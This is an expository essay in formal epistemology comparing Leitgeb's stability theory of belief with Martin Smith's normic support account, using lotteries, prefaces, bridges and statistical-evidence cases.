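Leitgeb argues in *The Humean Thesis on Belief* that the thesis entails closure, the Lockean thesis, and an agreement between decisions based on beliefs and decisions based on credences. The agreement is easiest to see where every option either succeeds or fails. Suppose a haulier believes that the bridge route will get his load there on time but does not believe that the ferry route will. If he acts on his beliefs, he takes the bridge. By the Lockean thesis, his credence that the bridge route will succeed reaches the threshold, and his credence that the ferry route will does not. If success is worth the same on both routes, and so is failure, then the bridge also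 has the higher expected value, so he would make the same choice based on his credences.

This argument doesn't hold when some failures are worse than others. The person offered a bet on Millard Fillmore's presidency that would win her a dollar or lose her a million should refuse unless she is practically certain, even if her credence meets a threshold of 0.99. Leitgeb can answer that such a bet changes the context and raises the threshold, perhaps to 1, so that she doesn't believe the proposition outright while she considers the offer. This keeps belief and action in agreement, but people then gain and lose beliefs as the stakes change, which is awkward if they need their beliefs to stay fixed in order to plan.

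In his reply, Richard Pettigrew questions whether a single state must play all the roles and obey all the norms that Leitgeb assigns to belief. He suggests that if there are all-or-nothing states besides credences, there may be several kinds, each playing some of the roles and obeying some of the norms. For example, the state that licenses assertion might not be closed under conjunction, while the state that supplies premises for planning is. Leitgeb's theorem would still be true, but the case for imposing all three postulates on a single state would be weaker.

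### Lotteries and prefaces

In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, what a person may believe depends on the partition, which is the way her question divides up the possibilities. If she asks which ticket will win, there are 1,000 worlds with a credence of 0.001 each. A set of 999 worlds is not P-stable, because each world in it is exactly as probable as the one left out. Smaller sets fail too, because they leave out more worlds. The only P-stable set is the whole set, so she believes that some ticket will win and does not believe of any ticket that it will lose.

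If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, the probability that it will lose is 0.999 and the probability that it will win is 0.001, so she may believe that it will lose. She may believe the same about ticket 2 when she asks about it separately. She never reaches the contradiction, because combining the answers for all 1,000 tickets requires a partition that distinguishes all 1,000, and relative to that partition she doesn't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose.

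Intermediate partitions give stranger results. Suppose she picks out 499 tickets and groups the rest together. The probability that one of the rest will win is 0.501, just above the 0.499 probability that one of her 499 will. She may therefore believe that all 499 will lose, although this is barely more likely than not. If she picks out one more ticket, she may no longer believe that any of them will lose. Leitgeb could say that a sensible context would call for a threshold higher than 0.501, but the only higher threshold this partition allows is certainty.

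The theory also keeps the handbook's author from contradicting herself, which Douven and Rott mention as an advantage its defenders could claim. But it greatly restricts what she may believe about the book as a whole. She has 500 statements and an independent credence of 0.99 in each. On the partition that distinguishes every combination of true and false statements, she may exclude the world in which all 500 are false. She may not also exclude the 500 worlds in which exactly one is true, because together they are more probable than any single world in which exactly two are true. The same happens at every later step. So the only uncertain thing she may believe about her book is that at least one statement in it is correct, and what follows from that. She may still believe each statement when someone asks about it separately.

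### The choice of partition

The dependence on partitions is the feature of the theory that critics attack most. It causes trouble even when the added distinctions have nothing to do with the subject. In Staffel's example, a person has these credences about two propositions p and q:

- p and q: 0.44
- p and not q: 0.32
- q and not p: 0.18
- neither: 0.06

The set containing the first two worlds is P-stable, since 0.32 is more than 0.24, so she may believe p. Then she starts to consider how an unrelated coin landed. Each world splits into a heads version and a tails version, each with half the original probability. The least probable p-worlds now have a credence of 0.16, while the worlds where p is false still add up to 0.24. The strongest P-stable proposition is now "p or q", so she is no longer permitted to believe p, although her credence in it is still 0.76.

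The threat comes from the peculiar evidence that either p is false, or p is true, q is false and the coin landed heads. If she learned this, her credence in p would fall to 0.4. She could not express this evidence on the coarser partition. Hardly anyone would ever learn such a thing in real life, and it seems unreasonable that she should lose a belief merely because she could learn it.

Staffel notes that Branden Fitelson and Gerhard Schurz found the same problem independently. Schurz proved that if the threshold is r, splitting every world into n equally likely ones always destroys beliefs when n is at least r/(1 − r), which is nine for a threshold of 0.90. While the engineer thinks about the roll of a die, she may go on believing that the bridge is safe, because each of the six safe worlds has a credence of 0.15 and the unsafe ones have 0.10 in total. But if she thinks about a raffle with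 nine tickets, each safe world has a credence of exactly 0.10, no more than the unsafe worlds' total, and she must give up the belief. She must also give up the weaker belief that at most one part is faulty. While she has both the raffle and the bridge in mind, she may believe nothing about the bridge that she isn't certain of.

Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on context in this way, because he thinks keeping both closure and the Lockean thesis requires it. He treats worlds as the cells of a partition that the context supplies, not as complete descriptions of reality, and in everyday life people reason with a few salient alternatives. On this view, an engineer thinking about her bridge has no reason to distinguish raffle outcomes, and if she starts to, she has changed the question. The reply fits Holton's point that people use outright beliefs because they can't keep track of every possibility.

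Douven and Rott find it unconvincing. They argue that people have convictions stored in memory that bear on what they may believe now, even if nobody is asking about them. Someone who contradicts what she said yesterday can't excuse herself by saying the context was different. They also doubt that serious questions involve only a few possibilities. They cite a study that tried to predict dementia from six factors, each with three levels. With two possible outcomes, that makes 1,458 worlds, and six factors is few by the standards of current data analysis.

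The reply would be stronger if something independent of the theory determined the right partition. A person's interests partly determine it, but they don't explain why an interest in a raffle should affect what she may believe about a bridge.

### Buses and uneven lotteries

Staffel also tests the theory on two restrictions that many philosophers accept: it is irrational to believe outright that a lottery ticket will lose, and to believe anything outright on purely statistical evidence. The theory does well at first. In the case where the Blue Bus Company runs 90% of the buses, we can treat the accident as a lottery among, say, 100 buses. "A blue bus did it" then covers 90 worlds, each with a credence of 0.01. It fails the test because each of these credences is less than the red buses' total of 0.10. In the eyewitness case, the more natural question is whether the bus was blue or red, and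 "blue" passes by 0.90 to 0.10. These results match the judgement that the witness can justify a belief but the market shares can't.

But the match depends on the tickets, or buses, being equally likely. Staffel describes a lottery with six tickets whose chances of winning are 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. When we distinguish every ticket, the set of the first two is still P-stable, since 0.3 is more than 0.2, the combined chance of the other four. The owner of ticket 3 is therefore allowed to believe that it will lose, which has a probability of 0.89. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, a ticket's owner who distinguishes every ticket is not allowed to believe that hers will lose, although the probability is 0.999.

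The same problem can be set up with statistical evidence. For example, one of six football spectators jumped the fence, and we know only which section each sat in and how common fence-jumping was there. If the probabilities of guilt match those in the uneven lottery, the theory permits us to believe that four of the six are innocent just because of where they sat.

According to Staffel, Leitgeb could reply that his theory is not about the ordinary notion of belief, but this conflicts with his stated aims. He could also reply that the context always raises the threshold to 1 in such cases. Someone who thinks about her lottery ticket realises that she would have the same evidence if it were going to win, whereas a newspaper would probably have reported a different result if the ticket had won. That may well explain why people hold back from believing that their ticket will lose. But this explanation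 relies on attention and evidence, not on the mathematics of stability.

Leitgeb's remaining option is to treat stability as a necessary condition and let context determine which stable propositions are believed. Staffel responds with the coin example, in which the person's stakes and evidence about p are unchanged and belief in p still seems reasonable, but the theory rules it out. If she is right, stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational belief in the ordinary sense.

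The coin example is harder to resist than the uneven lottery, which only troubles people who think that nobody should believe a ticket will lose. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre reject that assumption, and the coin example doesn't need it. Staffel's more general point also applies to theories other than Leitgeb's. We can interpret the worlds of any credence function as lottery outcomes, so no theory that bases belief only on the numerical values of credences can rule out believing that a ticket will lose, unless it requires certainty for every belief.

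### How often the theory permits belief

Hans Rott argued in 2017 that the theory is close to scepticism, because it seldom allows anyone to believe what she isn't certain of. His calculations covered only three or four worlds, and Douven and Rott used simulations to extend them to 1,000. They drew credence functions uniformly at random and counted how many permitted at least one belief in something less than certain. They compared the Humean thesis with the Lockean thesis and with Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly's odds rule, which excludes any world that is too improbable compared with the most probable one. At a threshold of 0.9, it excludes any world no more than one ninth as probable. The table gives the share of credence functions that allow an uncertain belief at that threshold.

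| Worlds | Lockean thesis | Odds rule | Humean thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 39% | 18% |
| 4 | 78% | 54% | 16% |
| 8 | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 12% |

As the number of worlds grows, the share for the Humean thesis levels off near (1 − t)/t, which is about 11% when t is 0.9 and about 1% when t is 0.99. With 1,000 worlds and a threshold of 0.9, about 96% of the successes come from sets that leave out a single world, so such a person may add to her certainties only the belief that the least likely of the 1,000 possibilities is not actual.

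The results depend heavily on the stability threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the person's credence has to stay above 0.9 on the worst supposition she takes seriously, which is far more demanding than having a credence of 0.9 now. The engineer could not meet this standard for any uncertain belief about her bridge. Leitgeb suggests that we can always keep the stability threshold at one half and use the Lockean threshold to set any stricter requirement. At one half the sceptical result disappears, and practically every credence function permits an uncertain belief. But the least likely world may be the only one a person can exclude.

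Schurz has a result that also applies at one half. With a Lockean threshold of 0.9, a person's strongest belief must leave fewer than ten possibilities open, because each has to be more probable than everything she has excluded, and there isn't room for many that are. So she can keep many possibilities open only if her threshold for belief is very high. Leitgeb's emphasis on small partitions accommodates this, but even with three yes-or-no questions, which make eight worlds, the Humean thesis at 0.9 is much more restrictive than its rivals.

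One may also doubt that random credence functions tell us much about people. Douven and Rott defend the method by arguing that, before we know anything about a person, we have no reason to expect her credences to lie in one region rather than another. But people's credences come from evidence. An engineer who has inspected a bridge ten times will have most of her credence concentrated on a few worlds, and credence functions like hers permit stable beliefs. The simulations are therefore better evidence about how demanding the theory is than about how many beliefs an actual person would have if it were true.

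One drawback of the odds rule is that it lets a person believe something she thinks is probably false, which Leitgeb's theory forbids. In a lottery where one ticket has a 10% chance of winning and each of 100 others has a 0.9% chance, the rule excludes all the others if we distinguish every ticket, because 0.9% is less than a ninth of 10%. A person who follows the rule then believes that the favourite will win, even though her credence in this is only 0.1. But the odds rule handles the coin well, because splitting every world in half leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

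### Learning and changing one's mind

So far the theory concerns a person's beliefs at one time. When she learns something, she updates her credences by conditionalization, and her outright beliefs have to change too. The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It says how a set of beliefs should respond to new information without mentioning probabilities. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change*, list its eight postulates, of which four matter most here:

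- Success: after learning E, she believes E.
- Consistency: her new beliefs are consistent, provided that E is.
- Inclusion: she adopts no belief that doesn't follow from her old beliefs together with E.
- Preservation: if she did not already disbelieve E, she keeps all her old beliefs.

Another requires the new beliefs to be closed under logical consequence, and another requires logically equivalent pieces of information to have the same effect. The last two, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, extend Inclusion and Preservation to information that is a conjunction.

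P-stable sets suit this theory because, of any two with probability below 1, one contains the other. A person can treat the larger sets as fallbacks. When she learns E, she finds the smallest P-stable set compatible with E and believes that the actual world is one of the E-worlds in it. Suppose that in the eight-world example she believes {w1, w2} and learns that neither world is actual. The smallest P-stable set compatible with this contains w1 to w4, so she now believes {w3, w4}. After conditionalization, w3 has a credence of 0.49, w4 has 0.34 and the rest have 0.17 in total, so {w3, w4} is P-stable by her new credences too.

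This policy satisfies AGM, and the result is always P-stable by the new credences. But it isn't always the strongest P-stable proposition, so the policy can conflict with the stability rule. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski 2025) illustrates the conflict with three worlds, which we can interpret as places where a bridge might have its one fault: the cables (0.40), the deck (0.35) or a pier (0.25). The engineer believes that the fault is in the cables or the deck, since 0.35 is more than 0.25, but she does not believe that it is in the cables. A test then confirms that the pier is sound, which she already believed. Her credence in the cables rises to 0.53, and "the fault is in the cables" becomes P-stable. She should now believe it according to the stability rule, but doing so would violate Inclusion, because it doesn't follow from her earlier beliefs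 and the test result.

This case gives a reason to side with Inclusion. Before the test, she had a credence of 0.65 that the fault was in either the pier or the cables, but she did not believe that it was. If she had, she could have deduced the conclusion about the cables from the test result. It is odd that 0.65 was too low for that belief when 0.53 is now enough for a stronger one.

Lin and Kelly proved that the difficulty is general. They say that a way of revising beliefs tracks conditionalization if a person always ends up with the same beliefs whether she derives beliefs from her credences and then revises them, or updates her credences first and then derives beliefs. As Mierzewski reports their theorem, no rule for deriving beliefs from credences that meets some minimal conditions allows AGM revision to track conditionalization.

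Lin and Kelly respond by giving up AGM and using their odds rule. Conditionalization doesn't change the ratios between the worlds that remain, so a ranking of worlds by their odds survives learning, and the two routes agree. But they lose Preservation. Suppose the engineer's credences are 0.60 for the cables, 0.30 for the deck, 0.06 for the pier and 0.04 for the railing. Under the odds rule with a factor of nine, she believes the fault is in the cables or the deck. She then learns it isn't in the cables. The deck is now only five times as likely as the pier, so she may no longer exclude the pier, although nothing she learned contradicted her old belief. On Leitgeb's theory she can keep the belief and conclude that the fault is in the deck.

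Leitgeb's response relies on the Humean thesis, which does not require people to believe the strongest stable proposition. In the three-world case, the engineer may go on believing only that the fault is in the cables or the deck, as AGM requires. She can even keep a Lockean threshold of 0.75, since her credence that the fault is in the cables is only 0.53. In other cases the threshold has to change. Suppose that the person in the eight-world example uses a threshold of 0.88, and so believes {w1, w2}. When she learns that neither of these worlds is actual, the fallback policy requires her to believe {w3, w4}, but her credence in that is only 0.83, so her threshold has to fall. Mierzewski doubts that there is any reason to change the threshold except to satisfy AGM. That might be reason enough for anyone who, like Leitgeb, accepts AGM on other grounds. But the tight connection between credences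 and beliefs is lost, since in the three-world case the thesis would equally allow the engineer to conclude that the fault is in the cables.

Mierzewski instead keeps the stability rule and conditionalization, and asks what kind of belief revision they produce together. His main result gives necessary and sufficient conditions, stated without reference to any particular credences, for the stability rule to be able to generate a given pattern of revision. The patterns it can generate satisfy Preservation but not Inclusion. Not all of them can come from a ranking of worlds by plausibility, which AGM and the odds rule both use.

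The stability rule also violates a principle about reasoning by cases. An urn contains four red balls, three green and three blue, and someone draws one at random. A person who follows the rule believes only what she is certain of about the ball's colour. If she learned that the ball was green, she would believe that it wasn't blue. If she learned that it wasn't green, her credence in red would be 4/7, or about 0.57, and she would again believe that it wasn't blue. So she would believe that the ball wasn't blue whichever she learned, but she doesn't believe it now. Lin and Kelly think that someone who knows she will accept a proposition whatever she learns should accept it already.

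Mierzewski suggests a possible defence. The agent knows that the ball is either green or not, but she need not expect to find out which, and she doesn't have to hold now a belief that she would form on finding out. The case is harder to defend, however, because when she learns that the ball isn't green, she comes to believe that it isn't blue even though her credence that it isn't blue falls from 0.7 to 0.57.

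Flaminio and colleagues consider evidence that doesn't make anything certain. They show that the P-stable sets correspond one to one with the closed sets of Lockean beliefs. They then build on 2025 work by James Delgrande and others that uses Jeffrey's rule, under which a person raises her credence in E to some value s below 1 and adjusts her other credences in proportion. Delgrande and his colleagues asked whether some value of s would make the strongest P-stable proposition agree with AGM revision.

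Sometimes no value of s works. Suppose a person gives four worlds, w1 to w4, credences of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. Her strongest P-stable set contains the first three. If she learns that the actual world is w1 or w2, AGM requires her to believe exactly that. Jeffrey's rule gives w1 two thirds of s and w2 one third. The set {w1, w2} becomes P-stable only when s is above 0.75, but then {w1} is also P-stable, and it is stronger. Flaminio and colleagues let her believe {w1} and set s to the middle of the range that works, here 0.875. Their method gives an answer for every consistent piece of information and leaves her credences unchanged when she learns something she already believed, but it gives up Inclusion and Superexpansion.

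## Martin Smith: belief and what would need explaining

Leitgeb's theory doesn't consider where a person's credences come from. It treats a credence of 0.99 the same whether she got it by looking at a bridge or from a table of accident statistics. Martin Smith thinks this difference in source can determine whether a belief is justified.

### A low risk of error

Many philosophers assume that a belief is justified when it runs a low enough risk of being false. Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*, divides this view into two claims and rejects both:

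- A person has justification for believing a proposition just when it is likely enough to be true, given her evidence.
- She has more justification for believing one proposition than another just when the one is more likely than the other, given her evidence.

To have justification, in this sense, is to be permitted to believe something as far as evidence and truth are concerned. We rely on this notion when we complain that someone stopped investigating too soon or made a claim without good grounds. So the low-risk view is not true by definition and needs an argument. The usual argument starts from the point that hardly anyone thinks we should believe only certainties. If a belief can be justified even though it might be false, it is natural to think that the chance of its being false must be small. Smith finds this thought appealing but knows of no more detailed argument.

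Suppose you walk into a museum and see a wall that looks red. Your eyes could mislead you, for example because of hidden red lighting or a problem with your colour vision. If the chance of this is one in 500, the probability that the wall is red is 0.998. Now suppose a friend is staying at a hotel where 999 of the 1,000 rooms have red walls and one has white walls, and the hotel gave her a room at random. The probability that her walls are red is 0.999, slightly higher than for the museum wall.

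You would tell someone simply that the museum wall is red. You would say that the walls of your friend's room are almost certainly red, but that you haven't seen them. If she checked out before you could ask her, you might say that you would never know what colour they were. Smith makes these points with a case about two laptops, adapted from Dana Nelkin. A random number generator sets the background on his own laptop, with a 99.9999% chance that it is blue. He can see that the background on his friend Bruce's laptop is blue. He thinks he should look at his own screen before he believes anything about its colour, but he needn't ask other people to check Bruce's.

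No threshold gives the right results for the two walls, because any threshold low enough to include 0.998 would also include 0.999, which should be excluded.

One objection is that if you can see that the museum wall is red, that fact is part of your evidence and so has a probability of 1. This follows from Timothy Williamson's view that our evidence is everything we know. Smith replies that if you were hallucinating, you wouldn't know that the wall is red, and your evidence would be only that it looks red. You would still seem to have better justification for the museum belief than for the hotel belief. Another objection is that nobody can put an exact number on the reliability of a glance. But the argument only requires the hotel belief to be more probable than the museum belief, and we can add red rooms to the hotel until it is. Smith allows that these judgements may turn out to be a prejudice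 in favour of perception, though he doubts it.

### Normal and frequent

If the museum wall looked red to you but isn't, something must explain why it looked red. Your friend getting the white room would need no such explanation, because somebody had to get it. Smith bases his account of justified belief on this difference. In his sense, evidence normally supports a proposition when, given the evidence, its falsity would need more explanation than its truth. He proposes that a belief is justified only if the believer's evidence normally supports it.

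"Normic" comes from "normal", and Smith distinguishes two uses of that word. "It's normal to be right-handed" is probably just a claim about how common right-handedness is. "Tim is normally home by six" can mean that if he isn't home by then, something must have held him up. This can be true even if Tim is usually late. If roadworks have delayed him every day for months, we might still say that he would normally be home by six if not for the roadworks. Smith (2010), in *What Else Justification Could Be*, compares this to the difference between a law that holds other things being equal and a statistic. "Matches light when struck" is such a law, and it isn't refuted by a damp match that fails to light. "Most of the matches in this box have red heads" is a statistic.

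According to Smith, normic support matters for justification because it gives a believer an excuse if her belief turns out to be false. Something must have gone wrong, such as a trick of the light or a lie, and she can point to it. If she believes that her friend's walls are red because of the odds, and they are white, she can blame only the way she formed the belief.

A critic could reply that we want true beliefs more than excusable ones. Someone who formed a belief about each of the hotel's 1,000 rooms from the odds would be right 999 times, while someone who looked at 1,000 museum walls would be right about 998 times. Smith can say that the person going by the odds doesn't need an outright belief to use them. She can have a credence of 0.999, which commits her to nothing about any particular room, so she makes no mistake if the walls are white. This shows that she loses little by withholding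 belief, but not that she would be wrong to believe. Ebert, Smith and Durbach explore the idea that there are two kinds of risk, one measured by probability and the other by normality. If there are, Smith needs a reason why justification should depend on normality, and the point about excuses is the main one he offers.

### Ranking worlds by normality

Smith makes the idea precise by ranking possible worlds from more to less normal. If N(E) is the set of the most normal worlds in which the evidence E is true, then

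E normically supports P if and only if N(E) ⊆ P.

In words, P is true in all the most normal worlds where E is true. This assumes that there are always some most normal worlds, but Smith also gives a slightly longer definition without that assumption.

The proof that normic support is closed under conjunction takes two lines:

1. If E supports P and E supports Q, then N(E) ⊆ P and N(E) ⊆ Q.
2. So N(E) ⊆ P ∩ Q, which means that E supports the conjunction of P and Q.

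Support also comes in degrees. E supports P more strongly than Q if, given E, it would take a less normal world to make P false than to make Q false. For example, an engineer inspects a bridge, and both its cables and its deck look sound. In the most normal worlds where they look sound, they are. Worlds where one of them has a hidden fault are less normal, and worlds where both do are less normal still. Her evidence therefore supports "the cables are sound", "the deck is sound" and "the bridge is safe" equally strongly, because each could be made false by a single hidden fault. It supports "at least one part is sound" more strongly, because that is false only if both have faults. In general, a conjunction has exactly as much support as its least supported part. By contrast, adding an uncertain claim to a conjunction usually makes it less probable.

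Even if normic support is closed under conjunction, justification may not be. In his draft, Smith treats normic support only as necessary for justification, and allows that high probability might also be required, in which case justification would not be closed. *Justification, knowledge, and normality* (2020) reads Smith's 2016 book as claiming that normic support is both necessary and sufficient, which would make justification closed. In *The logic of epistemic justification* (2018), Smith tests theories of justification against several other logical principles and tentatively concludes that a normic theory does best.

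### Lottery tickets

In a fair lottery, a win for ticket 1 needs no more explanation than a win for any other ticket. So ticket 1 wins in some of the most normal worlds, and the odds alone don't justify believing that it will lose. Adding more tickets makes no difference. Smith is inclined to think that even a probability of 1 doesn't justify believing some propositions. Suppose our measurements place the speed of light somewhere in an interval and favour no value in it over any other. For each exact value, the probability that it is wrong is then 1. But one value is correct, so we shouldn't believe that any particular value is wrong.

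This view avoids the lottery paradox, but a philosopher who already rejects closure will want another reason to accept it. Smith gives arguments that don't rely on closure in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*.

One of Smith's arguments is that a justified belief must at least be a candidate for knowledge. If you remember leaving your keys on the table, you know where they are unless something odd has happened, such as a very quick burglary. But even if a lottery runs exactly as it should and your ticket loses, you didn't know from the odds that it would lose. Someone who thinks you were justified in believing it would lose can answer that some justified beliefs could never be knowledge. Smith points out that this answer adds a new category of justified beliefs, unlike those we get from perception, memory and testimony.

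Another argument is that you should be surprised when a justified belief turns out to be false. But improbable events needn't be surprising. If you roll a 12-sided, a 10-sided and a 6-sided die, the chance of getting 11, 7 and 4 respectively is one in 720, but nobody would be amazed by that result. Similarly, it isn't surprising when a stranger wins the lottery with ticket 6255. You would probably be astonished if your own ticket won, but you have no more reason to expect your ticket to lose than to expect the stranger's to lose.

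Smith also argues that lottery beliefs are risky in a sense that probability doesn't capture. Your belief about the lottery would be false if the hand reaching into the barrel closed on a different piece of paper. It would take much more to make you wrong about the museum wall. Philosophers call a belief safe if it couldn't easily have been false. But Smith doesn't think justification requires safety. If you are hallucinating, your belief about the wall is false and so not safe, but on his view it can still be justified, because something abnormal had to happen to make it false.

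The last argument is about resilience. Suppose you believe from the odds that ticket 5472 lost in a lottery with 10,000 tickets, and then overhear a stranger say that it won. You are now justified in believing that it won, as much as you are in believing anything else the stranger says. Smith concludes that you had no justification for your earlier belief, because it did not weaken your justification for believing the stranger.

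But the low-risk view can also explain this change of mind. Suppose strangers name the winning ticket correctly nine times out of ten, and are otherwise equally likely to name any losing ticket. When you overhear the remark, your credence that ticket 5472 won should jump from 0.0001 to 0.9. A defender of the low-risk view can say that your earlier belief was well justified but easy to overturn.

### What people say about lottery beliefs

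Smith also helped to test whether other people share these judgements. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2017), in *Lottery judgments*, recruited 500 native English speakers online for two surveys and analysed the answers of 437. In the first survey, participants read about Harry, who believes that his lottery ticket has lost, and said whether his belief was justified. Harry's evidence varied between stories. In one he knew only that the chance of winning was one in 14 million. In another he had watched the winning numbers on the evening news. In a third he had watched the news and then learned that newsreaders get the numbers wrong one time in a million.

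| Harry's evidence | Said his belief was justified | Of those, totally confident |
|---|---|---|
| Odds only | 83% | 44% |
| News, with its error rate | 89% | 52% |
| News | 96% | 85% |

So most people disagree with Smith about whether the odds can justify Harry's belief. Some philosophers suggest that this is because people confuse "the ticket has lost" with "the ticket has very probably lost". To test this, Ebert and colleagues first asked some participants whether a belief that the ticket had very probably lost was justified. The extra question made no significant difference to their answers about the belief that it had lost.

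The second survey stated that Harry's ticket had lost, and also asked whether he knew this. Across all its stories, participants judged his belief justified in 90% of answers, but judged that he knew in only 19%. The odds affected judgements about justification but not about knowledge. When the chance of winning was one in 10,000, 82% said the belief was justified and 14% said Harry knew. When it was one in 10⁸⁰, 97% said it was justified and 17% said he knew.

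These results fit Smith's claim that lottery beliefs can't be knowledge, but they count against the idea that his account of justification matches how most people use the word. People rated beliefs based on the news above beliefs based on the odds, as Smith would predict. But they also found Harry's belief more justified as the odds against his winning grew, as the low-risk view predicts. Smith can accept all this, since his account concerns what justifies a belief, not what people call justified. He then has to rely more on his arguments and less on intuition.

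### Statistical evidence in court

In his 2016 book, Smith gives his own version of the gatecrasher case. Joe is one of 100 people at a concert for which the organisers sold only one ticket. A court would be much more willing to find against him if a witness testified that she saw him climb the fence, even if her testimony made his guilt less than 99% likely.

According to Smith, if Joe were innocent despite the testimony, the witness would have to be lying or mistaken, and there would have to be some explanation for that. If the only evidence were the attendance figures, Joe's innocence would not need a similar explanation. One person at the concert had paid, and it would be no stranger for that person to be Joe than anyone else. The same reasoning applies to the blue bus case.

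Research on mock jurors gives this explanation only partial support. Gary Wells found in 1992 that mock jurors were reluctant to hold someone liable on bare statistics, even when they would do so on less reliable testimony. But in a follow-up that Ebert and colleagues describe, most mock jurors in a civil case were willing to rely on statistics when these made liability 99.9% likely, though not when they made it 80% likely. If the jurors had been looking only for normic support, the higher figure should have made no difference. If Smith's account is right, they were wrong to find against the defendant at 99.9%.

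### Two hundred sound bridges

The most serious problem for Smith's account comes from closure. Suppose an engineer inspects 200 bridges and they all look sound. Given how it looks, each has a 0.99 probability of being sound, independently of the others. A hidden fault in any bridge would need explaining, so on Smith's account she is justified in believing of each bridge that it is sound. By closure, she is also justified in believing that all 200 are. But the probability of that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and she should expect about two to be faulty. With 2,000 bridges the probability would be about two in a billion, and her belief would still be justified.

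In *Risky belief*, Smith (2023) calls this kind of result the most alarming consequence of closure, but still defends closure. His account of excuses suggests one defence. If the engineer is wrong about the 200 bridges, at least one has a fault she couldn't see, and whatever explains her mistake about that bridge also explains her mistake about all 200. She can also keep her credence at 0.13 and plan for repairs. But then, like a handbook author who believes her book has no errors, she should be willing to bet against her own belief, here at six to one. If a minister asked her whether any of the bridges might need work, it would be reckless for her to simply say no.

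Denying closure also conflicts with some of our intuitions, as the case of the cables and the deck showed, and Smith doesn't think any treatment of the lottery and preface paradoxes can preserve them all.

The case is harder for Smith if, in each of the last ten years, at least one bridge that passed the engineer's inspection turned out to be faulty. She then seems justified in believing that there is a faulty one this year. On Smith's account, she can't be justified in believing this and also in believing of each of the 200 bridges that it is sound, because there is no world in which all of these beliefs are true. He can reply, as with the handbook's preface, that she should believe only that a fault is very likely. *Justification, knowledge, and normality* argues that preface cases like this are a serious problem for him. It proposes that knowledge depends directly on normality and that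 justification does not, and argues that this view explains the difference between perceptual beliefs and lottery beliefs as well as Smith's does.

A related paradox, due to Marvin Backes and Francesco Praolini, combines features of the lottery and the preface. Suppose the engineer learns from a reliable source that exactly one of the 200 bridges is faulty, but not which one. The probability that any given bridge is sound rises from 0.99 to 0.995. Yet if a hidden fault would be equally abnormal in each bridge, her evidence no longer supports believing that any particular bridge is sound. So she loses 200 justified beliefs by learning something that made each of them more probable. In *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, Smith (2020) uses the normic theory to defend closure against this paradox. He can point out that the engineer's position now resembles a lottery, since one of the bridges must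 be faulty, but this explanation doesn't make the result much easier to accept, especially with a million bridges.

### Statistics that seem good enough

Some purely statistical inferences seem to justify belief. Suppose someone lines up 1,000 fair coins and flips them in order, stopping as soon as one lands heads. She will reach the last coin only if the first 999 all land tails, which has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Surely we can believe that she won't flip the last coin.

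Cian Dorr, Jeremy Goodman and John Hawthorne used a plausible principle to challenge this belief. Smith (2018), in *Coin trials*, states it roughly as follows: if you know that a coin is fair, and you lack justification for believing that it won't be flipped, then you lack justification for believing that it won't land tails. Now consider the earliest coin in the line that you are justified in believing won't be flipped. It can't be the first coin, which is certain to be flipped. Suppose it is coin 30. Coin 30 will be flipped if coin 29 lands tails, so you are justified in believing that coin 29 won't land tails. But you aren't justified in believing that coin 29 won't be flipped. This contradicts the principle, and the same contradiction arises whichever coin is the earliest.

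Smith's theory implies the principle. If a fair coin is flipped in some of the most normal worlds, it lands tails in some of them, since tails is as normal as heads. So we aren't justified in believing that the last coin won't be flipped, only that it is overwhelmingly likely not to be. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith discusses a similar puzzle about what we may believe when someone is about to flip 100 fair coins, and says that it has no obvious solution. He compares his theory with the low-risk view and with a rival theory from Goodman and Bernhard Salow that also uses normality.

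The problem with the coins also arises in everyday cases. According to statistical physics, an ice cube in a cup of hot tea could grow instead of melting if the molecules happened to move in the right way, though the odds against this are enormous. If each arrangement of the molecules is as normal as any other, then we aren't justified in believing that the ice will melt, which is absurd. Smith could say that a growing ice cube would need explaining, whatever is true of the molecules. But then he has to say why we should describe the tea in terms of ice but the coins one by one.

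### What needs explaining, and to whom

What needs explaining can also depend on a person's interests. Tim's family may want to know why he isn't home by six. The engineer in charge of the roadworks expects everyone to be late, and would want to know how Tim got home on time if he did. Adding the roadworks to the evidence removes some of this disagreement, because Tim is late in the most normal worlds with roadworks. But if the roadworks went on for ten years, at some point being late would become normal for Tim even without the roadworks in the evidence. It is hard to see what determines that point apart from our interest in one pattern or another.

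Scientific theories also affect what would need explaining. Suppose scientists discovered that once in every million glances, a random burst of activity in the brain makes a white wall look red, and that this has no deeper explanation. A mistake about the museum wall could then need no further explanation, like a lottery win, and on Smith's account looking at a wall would never justify a belief about its colour. Smith might reply by appealing to his comparison between normality and an idealised model, which leaves out small disturbances to show an underlying pattern. A complete account of normality, which Smith says he isn't offering, would then have to explain why the model can leave out the one bad glance in a million but not the one white room in a thousand.

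*Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* (2019) argues that an explanationist account does better with the cases about statistics, by Smith's own standards for choosing a theory. On such an account, roughly, a belief is justified if its truth is part of the best explanation of the evidence. The museum wall looks red because it is red, but your friend's wall being red doesn't explain why the hotel has so many red rooms.

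Smith takes a counterexample to explanationism from T. Ryan Byerly. A golfer putts on a calm day and sees the ball rolling straight at the hole at the right speed. She seems justified in believing that it will drop in, and it would need explaining if it didn't, but the ball's dropping in later can't explain what she sees now. An explanationist could say that her belief follows from something that does explain it, such as the ball's speed and direction. That reply relies on prediction as well as explanation, and the explanationist would have to say which predictions count without also justifying the belief that a given lottery ticket will lose.

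### Smith and Leitgeb compared

Smith and Leitgeb both accept closure, and for a similar reason. Each picks out a set of worlds and lets a person believe whatever is true in all of them. Leitgeb uses a P-stable set, which depends on the person's credences, and Smith uses the most normal worlds in which her evidence is true. Smith's account sets no minimum credence for belief, but Leitgeb's set has to be probable, so everything she believes must have a credence above one half and at least as high as her threshold.

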